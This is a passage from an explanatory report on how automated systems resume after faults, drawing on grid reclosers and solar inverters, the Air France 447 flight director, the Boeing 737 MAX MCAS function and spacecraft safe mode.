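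On a complicated circuit, a crew can miss the damage. If they then close the switch, they send power back into the damaged line, as the recloser would have done earlier. PG&E's remedies include more training and better monitoring of such circuits. It has also identified line sensors as a leading way to detect problems before a crew restores power.

The company is also trying to shorten the wait. It activates the settings for 24 hours at a time, so they may still be on after rain has removed most of the danger. In a 2025 pilot, crews could check the current weather and, if the risk had passed, try re-energizing the line without patrolling it first. PG&E counted 11 successes. Two of these outages lasted less than five minutes and the other nine averaged 21 minutes, compared with the usual 137. In effect, the crew makes one reclosing attempt, but first checks how easily a fire could start, which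 a simple recloser does not do. Eleven successes are too few to show that the method is safe, and PG&E has not yet decided whether to extend it.

### When thousands of devices return at once

A recloser acts on one line, and the danger depends on the condition of that line. Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their direct current into alternating current and disconnect when the grid's voltage or frequency appears abnormal. Each inverter may be right to reconnect when conditions appear normal again, but thousands of them detect the same change at almost the same moment, and reconnecting together can disturb the grid again.

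Germany had to deal with this in the early 2010s. Europe's grid runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when more power is produced than used. Many German solar inverters were set to switch off at exactly 50.2 Hz, which was harmless while solar power was rare. But by 2011 about 315,000 installations, totaling about 9 gigawatts, needed new settings, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a presentation from a German grid body. On a sunny day, a modest surplus could have switched off several gigawatts at once, causing a shortage.

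The main worry was the sudden loss of solar generation, which is how *Mitigation Measures for Photovoltaics Retrofit* (Maslo and Kasembe, 2018) defines the problem. The inverters' return could have made things worse. Once the frequency had fallen back to normal, they would have reconnected at the same time, possibly recreating the surplus that had switched them off.

One solution FNN set out was for an inverter to reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose, and reconnect only once the frequency had fallen to 50.05 Hz. The gap between the two thresholds stops an inverter from switching on and off repeatedly around a single value. Another was to give different types of inverter different shut-off frequencies. Each type would reconnect at its own threshold after 30 seconds, so the inverters would disconnect and reconnect in groups.

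Changing the settings took years because no single organisation controlled the devices. The German government ordered the retrofit in 2012. NS Energy put the total at about 400,000 plants and reported that Denmark and Italy might need similar measures. By August 2014, 200,000 installations had been retrofitted, but pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) describes delays in coordinating network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Systems of 10 kW or less were exempt.

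Inverters now reduce their output in stages, which has been mandatory for new ones across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire. The warnings about mass shut-offs that still circulate are therefore out of date. In pv Europe, an industry representative rejects the claim that inverters switching back on could cause sudden, massive swings in frequency. He has an interest in the matter, but Bernd Engel, a grid specialist at the Technical University of Braunschweig, agrees with him.

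### The conditions for coming back

The most detailed rules for an orderly return to service are in IEEE 1547-2018, a standard from the engineering association IEEE for solar panels, batteries and other small generators on local networks. After a trip, a generator must meet all the following conditions.

| Condition | Default setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The grid is live and close to normal | Voltage 91.7–105% of nominal, frequency 59.5–60.1 Hz | Sending power into a dead line, where someone may be working, or into a disturbance |
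| It has stayed normal for a dwell time | 5 minutes | Returning during a brief recovery |
| Output rises gradually | Over 5 minutes | A sudden surge of power |
| The "permit service" setting is on | On | Returning against the grid operator's wishes |

On sites with less than 500 kVA of generating capacity, including ordinary houses, a generator may return at full power instead of rising gradually if it first waits an additional random time, up to five minutes by default. If 10,000 household inverters of 5 kW each returned simultaneously, they would add 50 megawatts. Random delays would spread this over five minutes, at about 33 inverters, or 0.17 megawatts, per second. Software engineers similarly use random delays to prevent retry storms.

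A fixed dwell time does not stagger the devices' return, because they all start counting when the power comes back. In a 2023 guideline, NERC, the North American grid reliability organization, warns that most older generators wait for up to five minutes and then resume almost together. This is most dangerous after a large blackout, when operators are rebuilding the grid piece by piece and it has little capacity to absorb a sudden change.

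Waiting to reconnect solar panels can also strain the grid. When power returns to a neighbourhood, water heaters and air conditioners that would normally run at different times may all switch on together. For the first five minutes, the area has no power from its local solar panels, so it can draw much more from the grid than it did before the outage. A longer dwell time would give better evidence that the grid is stable, but would also prolong the strain on it.

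The permit condition is the only one that leaves room for human judgement. Its default is "on", so the generator reconnects by itself unless someone has turned the permission off. If someone turns it off while the generator is running, the generator must trip within two seconds, and this requirement takes priority over the standard's rules for staying connected during disturbances. But NERC notes that the standard does not require any particular communication link. If a household inverter has no such link, the grid operator can't turn the permission off remotely, and someone may have to go to the house and change the setting by hand.

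## Air France 447: flight guidance that came back unasked

Flight guidance affects an aircraft only when a pilot follows it, whereas solar inverters act on the grid directly. On Air France flight 447, the guidance disappeared from the pilots' displays and came back six times without anyone requesting it. During the longest of these returns, it displayed a command to climb while the aircraft was entering a stall.

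On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up and climbed until the wings stalled. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

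The airspeed fault lasted about a minute. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, attributes the crash mainly to the copilot's abrupt inputs, the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and their failure to respond to the stall warning. It lists the returning guidance as one of several contributing factors.

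### What disconnected and what only disappeared

The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces and the autothrust sets engine power. The *flight director* only draws two green bars across each pilot's main display, one for pitch and one for roll. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is following the path the computers have calculated.

The same two computers run all three functions. They compare three sources of air data and reject any source that differs too much from the other two. If fewer than two sources pass, all three functions stop. On Flight 447, they did not all resume in the same way.

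| Function | When the speeds disagreed | When two speeds agreed again |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Disconnected, with an alarm | Stayed off until a pilot pressed its button |
| Autothrust | Disconnected, with thrust locked at its last value | Stayed off until a pilot pressed its button |
| Flight director | Stayed engaged, but its bars vanished | Bars reappeared by themselves |

The flight director's buttons stayed lit while the bars were missing because the function was still on and only lacked data. The bars returned after the sources had passed the check for only about one second.

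The pilots could have kept the guidance from returning, but only by switching off the flight director themselves. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed includes this step, along with switching off the autopilot and the autothrust. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s and found no sign that any crew had switched off the flight director. Air France's version of the procedure made the step easier to miss because it was split into two parts. A crew that judged the flight not to be in danger could go straight to the second part, which contained no reminder to switch anything off.

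### Six returns in four minutes

The BEA worked out when the bars were visible and what they were calling for.

| Time (UTC) | Bars | Guidance | Aircraft and crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Visible | Hold cruise altitude | Autopilot disconnects; the copilot takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:08–17 | Gone | None | Autothrust disconnects; the pilots notice that they have lost the speeds |
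| 2:10:17–21 | Back | Recapture cruise altitude | The aircraft is climbing |
| 2:10:26–36 | Back | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute | The other copilot notices the climb and asks him to descend |
| 2:10:42–43 | Back | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | The aircraft is still climbing |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Back | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | Stall warning starts at 2:10:51; the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet, then falls |
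| 2:12:52–58 | Back | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | The aircraft is falling, with the captain back in the cockpit |
| 2:13:57–58 | Back | Not recorded | The aircraft is about 30 seconds from impact |

Before the fault, the bars guided the pilot to hold the cruise altitude, and when they first returned, they guided him back to it. From the second return onward, they guided him to climb. The aircraft was already climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute by then, so the computers had apparently set the current climb as the new target, although the crew needed to stop it.

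During the second return, the pitch bar first called for a lower nose, and the copilot's inputs matched it. The bar then called for a higher nose while his colleague was telling him to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

The fourth return came four seconds before the main stall warning, with the bar slightly above the aircraft symbol. The warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the bars were visible for the first 49.

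### Why the pilot may have believed the bars

The BEA gives three reasons why the returning bars may have influenced the copilot. Bars that disappear when the data are bad seem trustworthy when they come back. They are also green and in the centre of the display, so they draw attention. The mode change appeared only in a separate line of text, which is hard to read while flying by hand and dealing with failures. Neither pilot called out a mode change.

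The first reason is the most troubling because the pilot's inference would have been sensible. The bars returned when two speeds agreed, but a pilot could easily take their return to mean that the guidance was right for the situation. The BEA suggests that he may have followed the bars believing they would keep him at cruising level. This would be a mode error of the kind Woods and Sarter describe.

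Two circumstances may have made the guidance more convincing. The bars could have led him to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up, which is also the pitch given in the stall procedure for take-off, when an aircraft is low and has plenty of spare thrust. The stall warning was also given only by sound, because the stall marking on the speed scale had disappeared along with the speed readings. The BEA cites experiments in which people tended to rely on what they saw when it conflicted with what they heard.

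### How much the bars explain

The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, so the BEA calculated it from the modes and the measured speeds. It had only partial data on the right-hand speed, so for the first two times the bars returned, it could establish only how high the pitch bar might have been. During the stall warning, when the calculation was more accurate, the aircraft symbol stayed close to the bar and on average slightly above it. This is consistent with the pilot either following the bars or pulling back for another reason.

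The climb began without them. The copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees in roughly the first ten seconds, and for most of that time there were no bars on his display. The BEA offers several other explanations for his inputs:

- He was startled, and had little training in flying by hand at high altitude.
- The blocked probes made the altimeter show a false drop of about 300 feet.
- He had wanted to climb out of the cloud for some time before the fault.
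- He may have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast.

In the 13 earlier cases, the bars also came back whenever they had disappeared, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from deliberate descents, crews kept their altitude to within about 1,000 feet. The bars' automatic return was therefore usually harmless, at least on flights whose crews were able to report what had happened.

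In its analysis, the BEA wrote that the flight director seems likely to have influenced the pilot, but in its recommendations it wrote that it is not certain the crew followed the bars. The evidence best supports the view that the bars did not start the climb, but may have helped to prolong it and may have made the stall warning easier to dismiss. To give later investigators firmer evidence, the BEA asked regulators to require recorders to store the position of the bars, and repeated an older request for a camera that films the instrument panel.

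### Should a pilot have to press a button?

In recommendation FRAN-2012-047, the BEA asked the European aviation regulator, EASA, to require a review of how flight directors reappear, and in particular of when the crew should have to re-engage them. The BEA argued that requiring a button press would make the flight director work like the autopilot and autothrust, which already needed one, and would prompt the pilots to check the mode and whether the guidance made sense.

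The second argument is stronger, because the bars were now guiding toward a different target and only a line of text showed the change. Waiting would also do little harm (*D* is small in the decision model), because the aircraft can fly without the bars and a pilot who has just lost the autopilot is already flying by hand.

The weakness is that people can press buttons without thinking. At 2:10:47, just as the bars returned for the fourth time, one of the pilots cancelled a caution light that had been on for more than 40 seconds. The BEA thinks this may have been a reflex, because the button was lit. A lit flight director button might have had the same effect.

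A longer dwell time would have stopped the flickering but not the return that mattered most. If the computers had waited another ten seconds before restoring the bars, five of the six returns would not have happened, because the data did not stay good for long enough. The fourth would still have happened at about 2:10:57, six seconds into the stall warning.

A companion recommendation, FRAN-2012-048, called for flight directors to disappear, or show suitable guidance, whenever the stall warning sounds. On flight 447, this would have removed the bars from 2:10:51, but not the earlier guidance to climb at 6,000 feet per minute.

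EASA's *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2014* (2015) lists both recommendations as open. EASA had begun a review, and as a result Airbus's A320, A330 and A340 would get modified computers that disconnect the flight director on a stall warning. EASA's reply does not specify whether pilots would have to press a button to bring the bars back after other interruptions. Measures for aircraft already in service were still under discussion.

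### A warning that returned at the wrong moment

The stall warning also stopped and restarted automatically. It relies on sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, and these need enough airflow to work. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning stops, however badly the aircraft has stalled.

Shortly after the captain returned, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, which stopped it. The warning was correct each time it returned, because the aircraft was still stalled. But lowering the nose was the right action and it set off the warning, while the mistake of pulling up silenced it. By then it was probably too late to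 recover.

The BEA asked for a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. EASA carried one out and decided against a change. It argued that the 60-knot limit prevents false alarms, and that nobody has established how the aircraft handles below that speed. These are reasonable grounds for not promising a reliable warning there, but pilots may think the silence means their actions are working. Airbus agreed to add a visual stall message to the main display, which may make the warning harder to miss while it is active.

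### When two wrong speeds agree

The computers restored the flight director bars when two airspeed readings agreed, but two readings can agree and both be wrong. Comparing three sensors works well when they fail one at a time for unrelated reasons, because the computers can reject the reading that differs from the other two. But ice crystals can block all the probes within seconds of each other.

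Blocked probes also tend to be wrong in the same direction. A Pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and the computers subtract the pressure of the still air around the aircraft to work out the speed. As ice fills the tube, the pressure in the probe falls towards that of the still air, and the measured speed drops. In an example from the BEA, an A330 whose indicated speed should be 272 knots shows only 97. Two probes blocked to about the same degree would both give a speed close to 97 knots and so pass the comparison.

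This probably happened on flight 447. During the first two returns of the bars, the left-hand speed and the standby speed were both wrong, so any two of the three speeds that agreed must have included at least one wrong one. At the fourth return, the standby speed was still wrong, but both main speeds had been correct from 2:10:46 at the latest. The bars came back a second after that time, with guidance to climb. The condition for resuming had really been met, as with the ice cream palletizer, but resuming was still unsafe.

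The danger is greater with the autopilot because it moves the controls itself. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0124R3* (2017), when two wrong airspeed readings agree, the guidance computers restore the flight director bars and allow pilots to re-engage the autopilot, which may then pitch the aircraft abruptly.

Re-engaging the autopilot already required a button press, but this did not reliably stop crews from doing so on wrong speeds. In seven of the BEA's 13 earlier cases, the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event, and in two of those the speeds agreed but were wrong. The BEA adds that the reappearing bars may encourage pilots to re-engage the autopilot quickly. A pilot who checks the speed displays sees the same agreement that the computers have already accepted, so, like Bainbridge's reviewer, the pilot has no independent evidence. The crew could compare the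 speeds with the pitch and thrust tables in the unreliable airspeed procedure, but the records from the 13 cases showed no crew using that procedure.

Regulators began with a procedure and then replaced it with software:

1. In directive 2010-0271, EASA had operators add instructions to the flight manual. The matching US rule, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, aimed to stop crews from re-engaging the autopilot, autothrust and flight director on similar but wrong speeds.
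2. Directive 2011-0199, and a 2013 directive for the larger A340s, required new software that blocks autopilot engagement when the airspeed is unreliable.
3. Directive 2015-0124 required a later version, which also detects stuck angle-of-attack sensors better. Once an aircraft has it, the operator can remove the 2010 instructions from the manual.

The first directive came before May 2011, when search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed. The software change made sense because crews under pressure had not been following the existing airspeed procedure.

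The new software runs in a separate set of computers, which move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick. These computers already took account of past speeds as well as current ones. If the speed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in a second, they switched to a simpler control mode with fewer protections. That is a deceleration of over one and a half times gravity, which an airliner in cruise could hardly produce. In 12 of the 13 earlier cases, and on flight 447, they latched in the simpler mode until the end of the flight. The computers that drew the bars, by contrast, started their checks afresh when the autopilot disconnected.

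The software blocks the autopilot, and EASA's description of it does not mention the bars. Rejecting wrong speeds also would not have prevented the guidance to climb at 2:10:47, because the two main speeds were correct by then.

### Keeping the autopilot on

Airbus has since worked on keeping the autopilot from disconnecting, which would remove the need to decide when it should come back. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes changes, based on its newer A350, that let the autopilot keep working with less air data. They rely on a "digital backup speed", an estimate that does not use the Pitot probes.

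The estimate uses mainly the aircraft's weight, its flap and slat settings, the load factor and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the wing. These quantities appear in the standard equation for lift:

*nW* = ½*ρV*²*SC*

Here *W* is the weight, *n* is the load factor (lift divided by weight), *S* is the wing area, *ρ* is the air density and *V* is the speed. *C* is the lift coefficient, which depends mostly on the angle of attack and the flap setting. If everything except *V* is known, the equation gives the speed. With sea-level density for *ρ*, the result is roughly the speed that an airspeed indicator should show.

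The older design needed two air data sources that agreed. The new design can check a single remaining source against the estimate. If more data are lost, the automation gives up some functions and keeps the rest.

| Air data left | What the autopilot, flight director and autothrust can still do |
|---|---|
| One source | Keep working, but without automatic landing |
| Backup speed only | Follow targets that the pilots select, but without automatic landing |
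| None | Hold level flight and heading, with flaps and landing gear retracted, while the autothrust keeps the speed in the middle of the safe range |

Even the lowest level might have been enough for flight 447. The BEA's simulation showed that, without pilot input, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude. An autopilot that held heading and level flight could have corrected the roll and spared the crew the sudden handover that startled them.

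The backup speed is accurate to within 15 knots, according to Airbus, but that accuracy depends on the angle-of-attack readings. The BEA equates one degree of angle in cruise with about 25 knots, so an error of 0.6 degrees would shift the speed by the full 15 knots. Angle-of-attack sensors can also fail together. In 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan when its crew lost control while testing the protections that depend on these sensors. Two of them had stopped moving earlier in the flight, according to EASA's summary of the accident. The backup speed is still a useful check, because ice that clogs a pitot tube does not necessarily jam an angle-of-attack sensor. A function that relies on a single angle-of-attack sensor, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, has no such check.

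Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), a brochure for airlines, reports that the changes reduce autopilot losses from system failures by 70%. That figure also covers failures of the flight management system, which cause most losses, and of landing gear sensors, so it does not show how well the design copes with blocked probes. Many aircraft also lack the changes. The brochure gives these shares of each fleet:

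| Change | A320 family | A330 | A380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot stays available after more failures | 52% | 25% | 91% |
| Digital backup speed display | 31% | 11% | In development |
| Limit on nose-up pitch after protections are lost | 20% | 0% | In development |

The pitch limit addresses what happened on flight 447 most directly, because it works regardless of why the pilot pulls back on the stick. No A330 had it when Airbus published the brochure.

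Keeping the autopilot on means it has to come back less often, but it can still disconnect for other reasons. Designers still have to decide which mode the guidance should return in and how the crew will know. Bainbridge's irony also applies, because pilots will get even less practice at flying by hand at high altitude, which the crew of flight 447 already lacked.

Using the backup speed also requires a decision about when to return to the normal one. Most Pitot blockages clear by themselves, so Airbus made the backup display reversible. On the A320 and A330, a pilot switches it on and off with a button, and the aircraft's failure display shows advice on which speed to use. The A350 switches between airspeed sources automatically, and Airbus plans the same for the A380.

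## Boeing 737 MAX: a function that resumed after pilots overrode it

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) moved part of the tail itself, whereas the guidance on Air France 447 could only suggest a climb. MCAS also started again after pilots overrode it. False sensor readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing a total of 346 people.

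### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, as in a tight turn or near a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains that a function called MCAS restored the required feel. It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop and the pilot had to pull harder to hold it up.

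MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. A single activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds at low speed, and by less at high speed. MCAS moved the stabilizer back once the angle of attack had fallen.

### How a correction re-armed it

Pilots adjust the stabilizer with electric trim switches on the control wheel, usually to relieve the force on the column. Pressing these switches stopped MCAS, but releasing them reset it. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

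The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian committee that investigated the Lion Air crash, traces this behaviour to an assumption that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully back to neutral. If they did, each activation would start from the same trim position and do no lasting harm. But MCAS reset after a trim input of any length, so even a brief press that didn't fully correct the trim re-armed it.

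MCAS took its reset signal from a switch that pilots use routinely, whereas a factory machine has a separate reset button. A pilot who pressed the switch to raise the nose was trying to stop MCAS. After a five-second delay, MCAS resumed because the reading was still abnormal. The delay was therefore not a dwell time, which would have required conditions to return to normal.

Boeing also disabled a second way for pilots to stop the trim. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts electric nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing suppressed that cutout whenever MCAS was active.

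For illustration, suppose the stabilizer starts at 5 units on the cockpit scale, where a unit is one degree and 0 is the nose-down limit. Each activation subtracts 2.5 units, and the pilot restores 1.5 each time.

| Activation | Trim after MCAS | Trim after the pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 (limit) | – |

A pilot who never touched the trim switches would stay at 2.5 units, because MCAS would not reset. A pilot who corrects 60% of each movement is already worse off after the second activation. KNKT lists leaving the switches alone as one of three ways to recover, but a pilot who had never heard of MCAS could hardly have guessed this, and would have had to keep pulling hard on the column.

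Trimming for as long as MCAS did was not enough either, because with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots' switches did. At one point on the Lion Air flight, the pilots trimmed for eight seconds and restored 1.6 units, or about 0.2 units a second, compared with 0.27 for MCAS. At those rates, the stabilizer in the illustration reaches the limit in a little over 70 seconds.

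### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, an engineer replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. From lift-off, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The two pilots' displays also showed different speeds and altitudes.

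MCAS first activated when the crew retracted the flaps, and ran for about ten seconds. The captain then called for the flaps to be extended again. This disabled MCAS for about two and a half minutes, though he had no way of knowing that it would. The flaps then went back up, without any discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed. In the remaining six and a half minutes, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots.

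The captain mostly kept the trim above 5 units by holding the switch for several seconds each time. When one short correction left it at 4.5, he brought it back to 5.5 over the next two cycles. He then asked the first officer to take over. The trim was at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Trim reached (units) | Pull on the column |
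|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 3.4 | 65 pounds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 59 | Until the recording ends | – | Near 0 | – |

Over the first four activations, MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed for 10 seconds. His pull on the column peaked at 103 pounds (about 46 kg), well above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a short effort with both hands. By then, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

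KNKT suggests that the captain's training or experience had taught him to trim for long enough and that the first officer's had not. It cites earlier remarks about aircraft handling in the first officer's training records. This may be right, but the first officer was also badly placed to take over. He had spent most of the previous minutes reading a checklist and answering air traffic control, and the published excerpts of the cockpit recording contain no warning from the captain about the trim. The captain may not have been able to give one, since the investigators concluded that the crew were reacting to the force on the column, not to MCAS.

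### Ethiopian Airlines 302

KNKT summarises the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary findings on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading rose to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed 15.3. After the autopilot disconnected, the recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabilizer. The crew countered with electric trim and then moved the cutout switches, which remove power from the trim motor. They reported that trimming by hand was not working.

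These pilots had used the switches that stop MCAS, but the switches also cut power to their electric trim. To undo the nose-down trim, they had to turn a wheel beside the seats by hand, which takes more force at high speed. Boeing's later revision of the checklist advises pilots to slow down to make the wheel easier to turn.

### What the safety analysis assumed

Boeing assessed a faulty MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, when the function could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In line with FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, first by moving the column and then by trimming away the remaining force. It classed the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

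In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and kept the classification. KNKT gives two accounts of how Boeing tested the change. In one, Boeing evaluated the larger low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it "minor"; in the other, no simulation covered the full 2.5 degrees. Neither includes repeated activation. The tests also imposed the stabilizer movement directly instead of feeding in a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not face a stick shaker or conflicting speeds.

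During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated faulty activations and judged them no worse than a single one, reasoning that pilots would trim each one out. Boeing had designed the reset on the same assumption, so the analysis could not show what would happen if it was wrong.

Because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to do two more rigorous analyses, one of which traces the effects of each component failure, and a single sensor was acceptable. KNKT estimates one sensor failure per million flight hours on the 737 MAX. That rate meets the limit for a "major" hazard (one per 100,000 hours) but not the limit for a "hazardous" one (one per 10 million hours). The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one failure.

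Fewer people outside Boeing had the relevant facts. The company briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the expanded function but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the expansion. Also in 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the FAA agreed, so airline pilots were not told that the function existed. According to KNKT, Boeing and the FAA did not discuss the failure that later occurred when they considered this proposal.

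The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel asked whether poor communication helped MCAS grow from a relatively benign function into a much more aggressive one without anyone addressing the consequences. The outdated safety assessment is good evidence that poor communication did contribute.

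### Could the crews have stopped it?

Boeing argued in its defence that the pilots already had a remedy. Under the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, which 737 pilots were supposed to know by heart, pilots use the cutout switches. These stop MCAS whatever its sensor reads. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and used the switches. The FAA concluded from their flight that an average crew who knew nothing about MCAS could identify the failure and handle it with existing procedures.

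That is a lot to infer from one success. The earlier crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to find the solution. Their captain had handed over the flying and was free to watch, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned him that the aircraft was diving. When he later switched the trim motor back on, the nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he switched the motor off again. He had restored power deliberately, was watching for trouble, and could reverse the change.

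The three-second assumption was right about how quickly pilots would react. On both Lion Air flights, they pulled back on the column within two or three seconds. But on the second flight, MCAS kept trimming for about ten seconds before the captain first used the trim switches, and he waited eight seconds the next time. Working out that an unknown function is moving the stabilizer, and will do so again, takes much longer than feeling a heavy column and pulling on it.

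The way MCAS resumed made this harder. Pilots had learned that a runaway stabilizer moves continuously. On the MAX, it stopped when they pressed the switches, stayed still for five seconds and then moved again, so each correction appeared to work. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

The crew of flight 610 were working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer had struggled to find. One step required the aircraft to be stable and in trim, which MCAS kept preventing. The crew reported a flight control problem but did not declare an emergency, and air traffic control then gave them eight heading changes. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the fault, but a software error had limited it to aircraft with an optional display. About 20% of airlines had bought that display, but Lion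 Air had not.

The earlier crew's success did not help them either. After landing, the cutout switches were returned to their normal position, and the captain's report mentioned neither the switches nor the stick shaker. An engineer who found the switches still in cutout would have had a reason to ask why.

The checklist could therefore stop MCAS, but it was a poor safeguard against a function that returned every 15 seconds on average. As a rough illustration, a pilot who fully corrects 95% of activations has about a one in four chance of getting through 26 without a lapse (0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26). The captain showed that a single lapse need not be fatal, but the next correction then has to make up for it.

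After the Lion Air crash, the FAA and Boeing found that the flight data were consistent with the function activating repeatedly. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised runaway stabilizer procedure as an interim measure, but the reset logic stayed in service. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019.

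### What Boeing changed

The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. Three changes affect when MCAS can act again.

| Change | How it works | Effect on self-restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both sensors | If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts down | Removes it for the rest of the flight |
| One activation per high-angle event | MCAS re-arms only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold | Stops the trim switches from acting as a reset |
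| Limit on total movement | MCAS shuts down if the stabilizer moves too far from where it was at the first activation | Bounds the harm from repeated activations |

On both accident flights, the sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the comparison, had it been in place, should have shut MCAS down before it could do harm. The shutdown is a latch, so MCAS stays off afterward. This has little downside, because MCAS isn't needed in normal flight and the warning light that reports its loss requires no action from the crew. The comparison can't detect an error when two sensors are wrong by the same amount, as the airspeed probes on Air France 447 probably were.

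Limiting MCAS to one activation per event corrects the original mistake most directly, because the limit works even if the sensor comparison fails. If the sensor reading stuck at a high angle, the pilot in the illustration would restore the trim from 2.5 to 4.0 units and it would stay there. MCAS pauses if a pilot uses the trim switches during an activation, and it may still resume after the pilot releases them if the angle remains high and is rising. But its total trim movement during one event cannot exceed that of a single activation.

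This remaining self-restoration seems justified. In a real approach to a stall, the pilot needs the heavier column immediately, and having to press a reset button first would be a dangerous distraction. Once the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack, there is also good reason to treat the next high angle as a new event. The old design reactivated without such evidence. A pilot repeatedly trimming against MCAS was a strong sign that it was wrong, much as repeated failures to restore a power line suggest a persistent fault. But MCAS had no lockout and started again after each correction.

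The limit on total movement is a backup safeguard that the FAA does not expect aircraft to need. Unlike a recloser's lockout, it restricts the accumulated effect rather than the number of attempts. It leaves pilots enough control to hold the aircraft level with the column, without trimming or using the cutout switches. The system resets the starting point for measuring total movement only after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight at a low angle of attack, which is a true dwell time.

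In one exception, if the computers detect an electrical fault in one sensor, they ignore that sensor and let MCAS continue using the other. If the remaining sensor then gives a false high reading, MCAS could still activate, but only once. The FAA considers two independent failures on the same flight extremely improbable.

These changes largely follow the Joint Authorities Technical Review's recommendation to design hazards out and rely less on pilots to contain them. Boeing also made the sensor disagreement message standard, and pilots now train on MCAS. The runaway stabilizer checklist, which used to apply only to continuous movement, now also covers movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, which would have included what both Lion Air crews experienced.

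## Spacecraft that must recover out of contact with the ground

Unlike the 737 MAX, a robotic spacecraft has no pilots aboard, and its operators may be out of contact for hours. Most spacecraft therefore respond to a serious fault by stopping work and waiting for instructions, a state called *safe mode*. This usually works well, but the Japanese telescope Hitomi broke apart in 2016 when its last fallback fired the thrusters the wrong way. For the New Horizons flyby of Pluto in 2015, engineers switched safe mode off for nine days because the spacecraft might have passed Pluto while waiting for instructions from Earth.

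### How safe mode works

In a typical safe mode, the spacecraft stops its planned work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun to keep its batteries charged, and listens for commands. People on the ground diagnose the fault from the data the spacecraft sends, then command it to resume its work. Safe mode is therefore a latched safe state, which the on-board software can enter but only people can end.

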